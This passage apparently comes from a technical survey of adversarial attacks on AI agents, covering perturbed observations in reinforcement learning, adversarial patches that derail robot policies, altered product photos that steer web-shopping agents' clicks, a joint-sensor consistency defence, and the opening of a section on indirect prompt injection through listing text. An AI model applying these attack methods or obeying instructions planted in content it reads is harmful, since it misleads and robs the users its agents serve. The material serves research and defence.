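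In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, and it never needs to choose at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that neither statement holds in general once the adversary is present. In their three-state counterexample, the best policy without an adversary takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The adversary then makes the first state look like the second, and the other two look like the first. The agent now takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing, while an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

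Likewise, a shopping agent that picked at random among all kettles under £40 would be immune to altered photos, but it would buy worse kettles when nobody was attacking it. The proof that an optimal policy may not exist relies on a similar trade-off. An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy in every state, but in some environments a policy can improve in one state only by getting worse in another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up, restates the result for stationary policies, which do not change over time.

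The theorem covers only policies that respond to the current observation alone, whereas most current agents also have a record of earlier ones. A designer can also still look for the policy that does best from one particular starting state.

### A bound on the damage

Although no policy may be optimal, Zhang, Chen and colleagues can limit how much a given policy loses under attack. Their bound uses the total variation distance, D, between two distributions over actions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For the shopping agent that moved from 70% and 30% to 49% and 51%, it is 0.21. With V as the policy's value without an attack, the bound is

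max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|. The loss is therefore small if no allowed change to the observation can move the action probabilities very far.

The bound is a weak forecast of actual damage. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, then α is 182. The agent's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so no attack can reduce it by more than 20, and the bound adds information only when D is below 20/182, or about 0.11. With γ at 0.99, D has to be below about 0.01. The bound also uses the worst state in the environment, which the agent may hardly ever reach.

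It has been more useful as a guide to training. It depends on how far a perturbation shifts the agent's choice of action, and the perturbation's size enters only through B(s). Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore penalise this shift during training. They report much better robustness to strong white-box attacks in ten environments, from Atari games to simulated control tasks. A more obvious approach, borrowed from image classification, is to mix attacked observations into the training data. In most of their environments, this either destabilised training and made the agent worse, or gave little protection against strong attacks.

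### What repetition does to the odds

Longer tasks help an attacker who needs an agent to make only one mistake, but hinder one who needs to control every step, such as by making a robot follow a whole chosen route. Suppose an attack succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one success in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and twenty steps, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and ten steps, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

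The steps of a real task are not independent, however. A patch or a product photo usually stays the same throughout the task, so if it has no effect at step one, it will probably have none at step two. In the extreme case, a patch with an average success rate of 5% per step might always work in 5% of scenes and never in the others. Over twenty steps, the attacker would then have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 64%. The same dependence helps an attacker who needs every step to succeed. If his patch always works in 90% of scenes and never in the rest, his chance over ten steps is 90% instead of 35%.

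An agent's actions also affect its later steps. One error may put a robot in a position that makes the next error more likely, or the robot may recover. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) observed both outcomes in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. An earlier patch attack caused brief deviations from which the robot typically recovered, while their own patch kept pulling it off course. Tasks with short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations before the end. Some models also choose many actions from a single observation. One robot policy that Liu and colleagues attacked predicts 32 actions at a time, so one misleading image can make all 32 wrong.

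The chance that a whole chain of steps succeeds is the chance that the first step succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given the first, and so on. Researchers can hardly work out these conditional probabilities from tests on single images, so they have to run the agent through the whole task with the attack in place. This is why most of the robot studies below report how often the robot completes its task.

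### Early attacks on game-playing agents

The first experiments of this kind used video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then used the single-step fast gradient sign method to perturb the images the agents received. A game frame has no correct label, so they assumed that a well-trained agent's preferred action was correct and made that action less probable. The attack does not account for later effects, so it is weaker than the adversary in the formula above.

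On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. This is only about a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 scale, so saving the frame as an ordinary image would erase the change. An attacker would have to insert it inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted for the model. The kettle seller could not do this, because he can only upload image files.

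Huang, Papernot and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the image while letting the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. In Pong, the best attack under this limit added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Perturbations built using one agent also worked on others. They did less damage when the agents had learned with different algorithms, but scores still fell substantially in most games.

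In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) perturbed frames only when the agent strongly preferred one action to the others, because an attack on every frame is easier to detect. A wrong action tends to do the most harm at these moments. In Pong, for example, the position of the paddle matters little until the ball approaches. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the same work also used a generative model to plan attacks that lured the agent to a chosen state. Luring the agent requires control over a sequence of actions, whereas a few well-timed mistakes may be enough to lower its score.

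Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained an adversary to play against a fixed victim in games between simulated humanoid robots. The adversary could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body. It often won without playing the game in any normal sense. In one game, it was supposed to block a runner but instead collapsed on the ground, and the runner fell over as well. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the attack largely stopped working, which suggests that it depended on what the runner saw.

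Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) later did the same to KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary was not a strong player, but it won almost all its games by leading KataGo into blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help. Every move was legal, and KataGo had a correct view of the board throughout. Accurate observations therefore do not protect an agent if someone else can choose which situations it faces.

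### Robots, patches and a textured ball

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Most of the 2026 studies test them in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The attacks differ in how much the attacker has to know and in what he wants the robot to do.

Wang, Han and colleagues give the attacker only the opening frames of a task, whereas earlier work let the attacker optimise a patch on a recording of the whole task. The attacker sees 10 to 40 frames, in tasks that can last hundreds of steps, and cannot change the patch after that. The attacker also needs some access to the model's internals, including its attention maps, which indicate which parts of the image the model associates with each word of the instruction. The attack puts the patch where attention is strongest, then optimises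 the pixels to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path as sharply as possible. The attacked model, OpenVLA, failed 81% of simulated tasks when the attack used 30 opening frames, and about 59% when it used 10.

An attacker can also design a patch to cause a particular action. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that this is harder than targeting a particular image. An attacker who wants a model to see a Rolex knows what a Rolex looks like, but the image that would make a robot stay still depends on the scene, the instruction and the position of the robot's arm. The researchers therefore optimise one patch over many frames. To keep the patch natural-looking, they use a diffusion model, which generates a picture from noise in small steps. They start from an ordinary picture with some noise added, and at each step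 they nudge the result towards a patch that produces the target action.

With full access to the robot's model, they compute the direction of the nudge from gradients. Without that access, they estimate the direction by showing the model many candidate patches and recording its actions, with a default budget of about 205,000 queries per patch. That seems practical for an attacker with a copy of the robot's software, but much less so for one who has to experiment on someone else's robot.

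Liu and colleagues assume access to only one policy, FastWAM, and test the finished patch on four others. They train the patch to maximise the change in the policy's internal state just before it produces its movements. Because they don't have to specify a wrong action, they can train a single patch across tasks that require different movements. Yang and colleagues use only the outputs of the models they attack. They compare how the robot behaves with two slightly different textures on the ball, adjust the texture accordingly, and repeat.

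| Study | What the attacker can access | Test | Success without attack | Success with an unoptimised patch | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Some model internals, opening frames | Real arm, two tasks | 72% and 58% | – | 12% and 8% |
| Han and colleagues | Full model | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues | Predicted actions only | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14% |
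| Liu and colleagues | Full access to one of five policies | Simulation, five policies | 93–99% | 62–92% | 24–50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Model outputs only | Real two-armed robot, two models | 43% and 60% | – | 18% and 28% |

The column for unoptimised patches matters because any unfamiliar object in view can make a robot fail. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a patch of random colours cut FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 62.25%, and the optimised patches cut it to about a third. The random patch had little effect on another policy, LaWAM, which completed 92.25% of tasks with it in view but only 36.75% with one of the optimised patches. Compared with the random patch, the optimised pattern therefore lowered LaWAM's success rate more than FastWAM's, even though the attacker had built it on FastWAM and had never accessed LaWAM.

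Han and colleagues count any failed task as a successful attack, as do Wang, Han and colleagues in their simulations. The 81% failure rate therefore includes tasks that would have failed without an attack. When Han and colleagues ran OpenVLA on the same four sets of tasks without a patch, it failed 23.5% of the time, and 46.3% on the longest tasks. Counting every failure is also a poor test of whether an attacker can choose the robot's action. Han and colleagues measure this separately, as the share of steps at which the robot performs the target action, and report that it was high. They built the patches for their "physical" results on a model trained with real-world data, but measured the success rates in simulation.

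In simulation, Yang and colleagues' full attack lowered the average success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points, and almost to zero in cluttered scenes. They don't report a test with a plain ball, so it is unclear how much of this drop comes from the texture. The ball's mere presence seems to explain only a small part of it. When they optimised the texture solely to make the arm's movements jerky, success fell by only 8 to 12 points, and a plain ball would probably do no more damage than that.

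A patch's effect can depend on where it is placed. Liu and colleagues put theirs under the object that the robot is supposed to pick up, and the same patch did much less damage elsewhere on the table. In six tasks with two movable objects, they put the patch under the second one. The robots completed only 10 of 300 runs with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with another, but in about nine out of ten failed runs, the robots had handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore let most of a task go ahead and choose which part would fail, without changing the patch.

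Two of the studies in the table measured success rates on real robots. Wang, Han and colleagues mounted a printed 18-centimetre patch facing the camera and ran each task 50 times with it and 50 times without. The success rate fell about as much as in simulation, but they did not compare the patch with an unoptimised print. Yang and colleagues tested their ball on five tasks. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot. Han and colleagues demonstrated their patch on an arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. Someone who can show and hide a patch this way can also choose when to attack, as Lin and colleagues' adversary did in Atari games.

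### Phantom robots and a consistency check

Every task requires the policy to locate the robot's arm, so a patch that interferes with this would also disrupt tasks it wasn't made for. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) examined how several such patches affect a robot's vision encoder. One patch had been optimised only to make the robot's movements wrong, yet at the patch's location the encoder produced features much like those it produces for the robot's own arm. They call this a phantom robot, as if a second robot had entered the scene. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, suppresses the features of the real arm.

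To test this explanation, Wang, Xu and Li inserted a picture of a second, ordinary-looking robot arm into the scene. OpenVLA's success rates on the four sets of tasks fell from between 53% and 78% to between 1% and 7%. A newer model, π₀, did better, but its success rates still fell from between 85% and 95% to between 25% and 61%. These results support their explanation, because the picture had no optimised pattern that could have caused the failures in some other way.

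Their defence uses the fact that a robot has a second source of information about its arm. Sensors in the joints measure its position (proprioception), and a patch in front of the camera cannot change these measurements. The check works as follows:

1. From the joint readings, the known shape of the arm and the position of the camera, the software calculates where the arm should appear in the image.
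2. It compares the features of each part of the image with typical robot features and typical background features. This shows where the model's vision encoder places the robot.
3. It measures how far the two locations are apart and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, it finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the model, a few at a time, until the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a preset limit.

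The method needs only some normal images, from which it learns the typical features, and it requires no retraining or examples of attacks. Under eight different attacks, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of tasks in any set without the defence and between 40% and 75% with it. The defence hardly changed its performance when there was no attack. A real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed 16 of them.

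An attacker who knows about the check could try to avoid it, so Wang, Xu and Li optimised patches that had to leave the robot's features intact, and others that had to keep the mismatch small. The more strictly they enforced either condition, the less damage the patches did, until the patches were about as harmless as random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only variants of one attack on one model and one set of tasks.

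The check also depends on information that the attacker cannot alter. A shopping agent has no joint sensors, and its closest equivalent would be a field that the platform fills in and the seller cannot edit. Even on a robot, the check covers only attacks that disturb how the model perceives the arm. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attack could change how the model perceives an object in the task and leave the arm's features alone. The patch that Liu and colleagues place under a chosen object might work this way, as might the patch that Wang, Han and colleagues use to draw attention away from the objects in the instruction. Wang, Xu and Li did not test their defence against either patch.

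## Perturbed images against web and computer-use agents

A robot policy turns a camera image into movements inside a single model, whereas a web agent runs ordinary software before and after its model. A browser draws the page, a program takes a screenshot and lists what the agent could click, and another program turns the model's answer into a click. The altered kettle photo in variant A has to get through all of this software, none of which the seller controls.

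### From the uploaded photo to the click

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, trace this path for agents that choose among labelled elements of a page. With the seller's upload and an optional captioner added, it looks like this:

1. The seller uploads his photo. The shop may shrink and compress it.
2. The user's browser draws the search page, where the photo is one tile among many. The seller chooses neither its position nor its neighbours.
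3. The agent takes a screenshot and lists the candidates, meaning the elements it could click. Each candidate gets a label, such as 21, which may be different the next time the page loads.
4. In some agents, a captioner (a small model that describes images in words) adds a description of each photo. The software also resizes the screenshot to suit the main model.
5. A vision encoder turns the screenshot into numbers. The language model combines these with the user's request and the list of candidates, and answers in free text, for example that it will click element 21 because it matches the request.
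6. A parser extracts the command, here a click on 21, and discards the rest of the answer.
7. The browser looks up which element has this label and clicks it.

Some agents output screen coordinates instead of a label, in which case the right answer changes whenever the listing moves.

An attack can succeed at one step and still fail overall. For example, the altered photo might get the model to write that the seller's kettle looks excellent, while the command at the end of its answer names another listing. The parser keeps only the command, so the agent opens that other listing. Researchers who score the model's text would count this as a success, even though the agent didn't open the seller's listing.

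### Compression, layout and changed requests

Compression can greatly weaken these attacks because it discards the kind of fine detail that makes up a perturbation. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked four open models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On one of them, Qwen3-VL, agents chose the attacker's product in 93% of trials. After ordinary JPEG compression, this fell to 22%, close to the 20% rate with no attack. The other three models showed the same pattern.

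WebMirage, an attack by Han, Li and colleagues, had twice the budget, and the same compression setting lowered its success only from 91.9% to 75.2%. The larger budget may explain part of the smaller drop, but the two attacks also work differently. Attackers can also prepare for compression. When Seip and Hein included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, average success on compressed images rose from about 23% to 41%.

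WebMirage tested agents on real websites, using a browser that replaced one image on the researchers' own computer. They never uploaded an altered image to a real shop. This was the responsible choice, but it skips step 1, so the headline rates don't reflect any changes a shop makes to uploaded photos.

The size of the photo on the page matters about as much. In a controlled test with four products, WebMirage succeeded in 62.8% of cases when the altered image took up 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5%, and 97.4% at 10%. The image's position and the neighbouring products matter less if the attacker has prepared for them. The success rate was 97.4% with one unfamiliar competing product on the page and 91.4% with three. It fell to 80.0% when the altered image also moved to positions not used in the optimisation.

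The seller also can't know how the user will word the request. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) explicitly targets this problem by searching, with full access to the model, for a single perturbed image that draws the same response to many different questions. Rewording did little to stop the other attacks. Han, Li and colleagues had a language model write 30 versions of each request, and the average success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. The success rate of Seip and Hein's attack changed by about one percentage point at most. In both tests, however, the user still wanted the same thing. A user who asks for the cheapest kettle instead of the best one presents the attacker with a different problem, because the photo then has little bearing on the choice.

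### Computing gradients through a screenshot

Projected gradient descent computes its gradients by multiplying the derivatives of every stage between the pixels and the model's output, so a single stage without a usable derivative blocks the calculation.

Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, found two such stages. Monitors display colours differently, and the operating software adjusts a page's colours according to a profile for each type of monitor. The agent's screenshot shows the adjusted colours. The usual resizing programs also lack derivatives. The researchers replaced the resizing with a version that has them, and trained a neural network to imitate the colour adjustment, using 16,240 pairs of images before and after it. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's problem becomes

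maximise log p( a* | g, r(N(I + d)), h ) with −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Here I is the page as the browser draws it, d the perturbation, N the network that imitates the monitor, and r the replacement for resizing. The attacker wants action a*, usually a click at one exact point on the screen, given the user's task g and the earlier actions h. The attacker needs N only while searching for d, and the researchers tested the finished perturbation with the real colour adjustment.

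The researchers attacked five small open models with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and between 96% and 98% of attempts produced the exact click the attacker wanted. Pop-ups with written instructions did so in at most 35% of attempts. Earlier attacks optimise the perturbation directly on a screenshot. When the researchers put these perturbations into the page itself, which changed their colours, none of them worked on any model.

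Wang, Bloch and colleagues call their attack a prompt injection, although it contains no text. It requires far more control than the kettle seller has. The attacker has to run code in the page to read the rendered pixels, add the perturbation and lay the original buttons invisibly on top, so that people can still use the site. The attacker also needs the model's weights and a separate perturbation for each combination of page, request and target click. The researchers did not test any closed models.

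The zero success rate may not carry over to a product photo, because the seller only needs the agent to choose his listing rather than click at one exact point. But he can't choose the buyer's monitor, so a photo that works on his own computer may still fail on the buyer's.

### The agent as a graph of components

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, did much to establish this line of research. Seip and Hein use its attacks as a baseline, as do Han, Li and colleagues. The study uses 200 attack tasks built on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change one image by at most 16/256 per pixel value. That image makes up less than 5% of the screenshot. The attacker may try to make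 the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price, or do something the agent's user did not ask for, such as adding the item to the basket.

Wu and colleagues picked tasks that an agent could solve when it was not under attack, and started each run on the page with the altered image. Their success rates therefore apply only to cases where the agent reaches that page.

To find out where an attack gains or loses strength, they describe the agent as a graph. Each component, such as the captioner or the model that chooses actions, is a node, and an arrow e shows that one component's output goes to another. An output c counts as adversarial, written AdvIn(c) = 1, if a component that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal. Otherwise AdvIn(c) = 0. The weight of the arrow is the average over all outputs that pass along it:

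λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

In their example, 80% of the captions push the agent towards the attacker's goal, so the arrow from the captioner has a weight of 0.8. If the next model follows such captions half the time, the arrow leaving it has a weight of 0.4. A developer who later replaces a component near the end of the graph can reuse the weights already measured for the components before it.

The captioner was a serious weakness. Developers add one because it helps agents complete more tasks, and it is often an open model that an attacker can download. Wu and colleagues made faint changes to images so that the captioner would produce a sentence of their choice, often an instruction to the agent. This worked for 92% of images. The agent's model then received the sentence as plain text in its input.

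In tests on two models that are now outdated, this attack made an agent based on GPT-4V carry out the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks, and one based on the newer GPT-4o in 31%. The researchers suspect GPT-4o's rate was lower because its training had taught it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Writing the instruction openly in a listing's text succeeded in 40% of tasks with GPT-4o, not far above the rate for the altered image.

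The attack was much weaker without an open captioner. In that case, the researchers optimised the image on four public CLIP models, moving it towards a description of what the attacker wanted it to appear to show and away from a description of what it really showed. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them were wrong in the intended way, and the attacker's goal was achieved in 19% of tasks. That rate fell to 10% when GPT-4o saw only the whole screenshot.

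A separate test helps explain the drop. Wu and colleagues put an altered image next to three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that fitted the attacker's description. The model picked the altered image in 29% of trials with a small image in a large screenshot, and in 55% with a larger image in a small screenshot. Accurate text about the original image lowered these rates to 13% and 38%. The kettle seller's honest product title can therefore make his altered photo less likely to fool the model. He could also change the title, but then anyone could see that it was false.

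### Why a second check can help or hurt

Some agents include a component that reviews what the action model does. In one design, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. If not, it writes feedback and the agent tries again. In another, the action model proposes several actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout and gave each component either an accurate caption of the altered image or the attacker's false one. Without a reviewing component, the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks.

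| Who reads the false caption | Agent with an evaluator | Agent with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action model | 25% | 26% |
| Only the reviewing component | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

In every 100 tasks, the first attempt reached the attacker's goal 31 times. An evaluator with an accurate caption accepted 18 of these attempts and rejected the other 13. The action model was still reading the false caption, so second attempts added 7 successes for the attacker, for a total of 25.

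When the evaluator read the false caption as well, it accepted 21 of the bad first attempts. It also rejected some good attempts and wrote feedback that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts now added 15 successful attacks, for a total of 36. Even when the action model had an accurate caption, misleading feedback from the evaluator made the attack succeed in 8% of tasks.

The value function failed in a similar way. An agent that considers several actions will sometimes include a bad one it would otherwise have ignored, and a misled value function can score that action highest.

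With 200 tasks, a difference of five or six percentage points is only ten or twelve tasks, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But both designs show the same pattern, because an evaluator that looks at the same altered photo gives the attacker another component to mislead and another chance to succeed. A reviewer helps if it has information that the attacker can't change, such as the robot's joint sensor readings in the check by Wang, Xu and Li.

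### Changing a choice without a command

The captioner attack usually puts an instruction into the agent's input. Seip and Hein show that an attacker can do without one. Their attack, PRAC, works on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input as it produces each token. They alter a product photo so that the model gives it as large a share of its visual attention as possible:

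maximise the average of log( attention to the attacker's photo / attention to the whole screenshot )

The average covers the output tokens that depend most on the image and the attention heads (parallel units within each layer of the model) that use it. It also covers every position the photo could take on the page, with different competitors around it. The researchers chose this indirect goal because the correct click coordinates depend on where the photo appears, so the attacker has no fixed output to aim for. The attacker needs the weights of the model or of the open model it is based on.

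The experiment tested 40 altered photos in a mock shop that showed five products at a time. Averaged over four open models, agents chose the target in 20.7% of trials without an attack and 83.7% with one. Optimising the photo to produce a particular line of reasoning in the model's answer, with the same budget, resulted in a rate of 61.1%, and writing "Choose this product" visibly across the photo resulted in 35.5%. The attack raised the photo's share of visual attention from 5–7% to 16–28%, as it was designed to do.

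The attack would work best when the target product was already a reasonable choice, as it was in this shop. All five products were of the type the user wanted, and the page showed no prices, so the agent could pick any of them without disobeying its user. Seip and Hein left out prices to study choices between equally acceptable products. On a mock booking site with eight listings, where agents could also compare prices and ratings, the average success rate was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without an attack. The rate under attack ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

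An attacker may not need the exact model an agent runs on. Many developers adapt open models, and photos optimised on the original worked almost as well on three of four adapted versions. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, success fell from 94% to 58%. Seip and Hein then optimised each photo on three models at once and tested the photos on two small commercial models. Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite chose the target in about 25% of trials, compared with 21% to 24% for the unaltered photo. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 18% to 19% of trials, slightly less often than without the attack.

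### Making the click happen

WebMirage aims at the last steps of the path, where the model's answer becomes an action. Han, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can study the agent's code and model in advance, but controls only one image during the task. They optimise the perturbation in four steps:

1. They identify the places on a page that hold the same kind of item, such as the tiles in a product grid.
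2. They build many versions of the page, with the attacker's image in different tiles and other products around it. For each version, they work out which label the agent would give to the attacker's item.
3. They trace how the agent's code processes the model's answer, to find the tokens that affect the click.
4. They adjust the image within the budget to make those tokens more probable, using the correct label for each version of the page.

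The third step shortened the text that the attack had to make the model produce from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average, and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. When an attack tries to dictate the model's whole answer, most of the optimization goes toward explanations that the parser discards.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the attacks choose labels. Chameleon, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, always aims for the same label, even if that label belongs to another product once the page has changed. It succeeded in at most 18.4% of cases with any agent. The researchers point out that this low rate does not show that the agents were robust, since the attack may have aimed at the wrong product.

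The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and in VisualWebArena's shop. The researchers kept only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, had picked a different item and finished the job. These are the rates they report for three large retailers, with two research agents:

| Website | SeeAct | SeeAct, request reworded | WebVoyager | WebVoyager, request reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
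| Amazon | 96.7% | 91.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Walmart | 100% | 95.5% | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| Target | 91.7% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 84.1% |

The table covers agents that run on small open models and gives little information about the sites themselves. Averaged over five models, SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 91% to 94% of cases on the retail, accommodation and tutoring sites among the 13 tested, and in 74% on Care.com, the only home-service site. The pictures on Care.com are smaller, and users often ask for things a photo can't show, such as a babysitter with experience.

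Once an agent had chosen the attacker's item, it usually went on to buy or book it. SeeAct clicked the item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Of the 265 runs that stopped in between, 240 ended because of loading errors, pop-ups or login pages, and only 25 because the agent itself deviated from the task. When the altered image appeared on a page but did not fit the request, agents picked it in no more than 3% of cases.

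Han, Li and colleagues also replaced the labels with random six-character codes that changed at every step. The attack's success rate on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agents could hardly use the codes even without an attack, and completed only 15.9% of the tasks that all of them had completed with the original labels. The drop is therefore not good evidence that the attack depends on predictable labels.

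### Why a false impression may transfer better than a command

All of the WebMirage success rates reported so far come from models whose weights the attacker had. Han, Li and colleagues also tested finished images on other models. The last column below shows how much the image reduced the loss for the attacker's command. A lower loss means that the model assigns the command a higher probability.

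| Built on | Tested on | Clicked the attacker's item | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Related models** | | | |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | VILA | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| **Different families** | | | |
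| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.6 | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.5 | 4.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 46.3% |

When the image was used against a model from a different family, it still made the attacker's command more probable every time, but the agent seldom carried the command out. OpenFlamingo's loss fell slightly more than ShareGPT4V's, but its success rate was less than a third of ShareGPT4V's. The earlier example with two listings shows the same threshold effect.

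The loss may also overstate how far the model moved towards the attacker's item. A command consists of several tokens, and usually only the label distinguishes one product from another. If the image mainly made the word "click" more probable, the loss would fall without making the model more likely to choose that item.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, made six production models misread images without access to any of their weights. They attribute this to basic visual features that many models share, and note that images carrying an injected instruction transfer less reliably between models. No such shared feature ties an image to "click 21", because the number 21 is specific to one version of one page and the command's format is specific to one agent.

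A false impression also gives the seller more room for error, because any answer that treats his kettle as the better one would suit him. The agent then finds the current label and writes the command in the correct format for him, because it has judged that this is what the user wants.

In return, the attacker gives up some control. A photo that looks luxurious can't hide a high price in the page's text, so the attack's success still depends on what the user wants, which it wouldn't if the attacker could dictate the click.

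The published results only partly fit this explanation. PRAC dictates no command, yet it had almost no effect on the two commercial models. Transfer may depend on whether an attack uses visual features that many models share or, like PRAC, the internal workings of one language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that makes a model describe a tank as an ambulance, but it claims transfer only to systems with the same vision encoder or architecture. If that is the limit, false impressions may also transfer to fewer models than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

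Attacks on perception have also done poorly inside agents. Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack had a 10% success rate when GPT-4o saw the whole screenshot. When Seip and Hein tried the same method on four open models, agents chose the target in 19.7% of trials, no more often than without an attack. Zhang and colleagues mostly showed models a few large pictures, and their test with a shopping page used a single pair of products. Their success may be due as much to the size of the images as to the kind of attack.

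To separate these explanations, researchers would have to attack the same photo in the same shop, with the same budget and surrogate models, and change only the goal of the optimisation. One version would aim to make the kettle look like a luxury one, another to get a click on its current label, and a third to draw attention to it. They would then test all the photos on agents whose models were not used in the optimisation, and record what each model identifies in the photo as well as what it clicks. An unaltered photo and one with random noise would provide the baselines. A real picture of a luxury kettle in the same tile would show how well the first attack could work if it made the kettle look exactly like a luxury one.

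If the luxury version worked almost as well as the real luxury picture on unfamiliar models while the click version failed, this would support the idea that impressions transfer better than commands. If the models misread the photo but still clicked another kettle, the attack would be failing at the step from seeing to choosing. If every version failed in a small tile and the luxury version worked in a large one, image size would explain much of the present contrast. Testing pairs of models with the same vision encoder but different language models would show which component has to match for the attack to transfer. Repeating the test with a user who wants the cheapest kettle would also help, since a false impression of luxury should then stop working, while an attack that really controls the click should still work.

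## Indirect prompt injection, and whether it is a kind of adversarial example

In variant B, the kettle seller leaves his photo unaltered and adds a sentence to the product description telling any agent that reads it to buy this kettle, whatever its user asked for. He needs no surrogate model or gradients. Like the altered photo, the sentence is part of the listing, reaches the same model and can lead to the same purchase. One could therefore call it an adversarial example made of words, or one could argue that misjudging a picture and obeying a stranger's instructions are different problems.

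### How an instruction gets in through data

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone with no direct interface to the system places a prompt in data that the system will probably retrieve while working for someone else. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, for example someone trying to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions.

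Greshake and colleagues mention that an attacker can plant instructions in code repositories, in emails to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, and in public web pages, which the attacker can push up the search rankings. The injection can also be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. When Greshake and colleagues tried the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on the open page affected the model even if a human visitor could not see them.

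Researchers disagree about what counts as indirect prompt injection. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow definition, which mainly covers content from the agent's environment, such as web pages and emails, and a broader one that also covers tools, memory and skills (reusable sets of instructions for an agent). Both definitions include product descriptions.

Indirect prompt injection works because instructions and data share one input. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) explains that an application typically builds its prompt from a template, in which the developer writes the instruction segments and the software fills the data segments with outside content. The template separates the two, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens and must infer from meaning and context which parts to act on.

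In the kettle task, this happens as follows:

1. The context holds the developer's system prompt and the user's request for the best kettle at no more than £40.
2. The agent opens the seller's listing, and the software adds the page's text to the context, including the seller's sentence.
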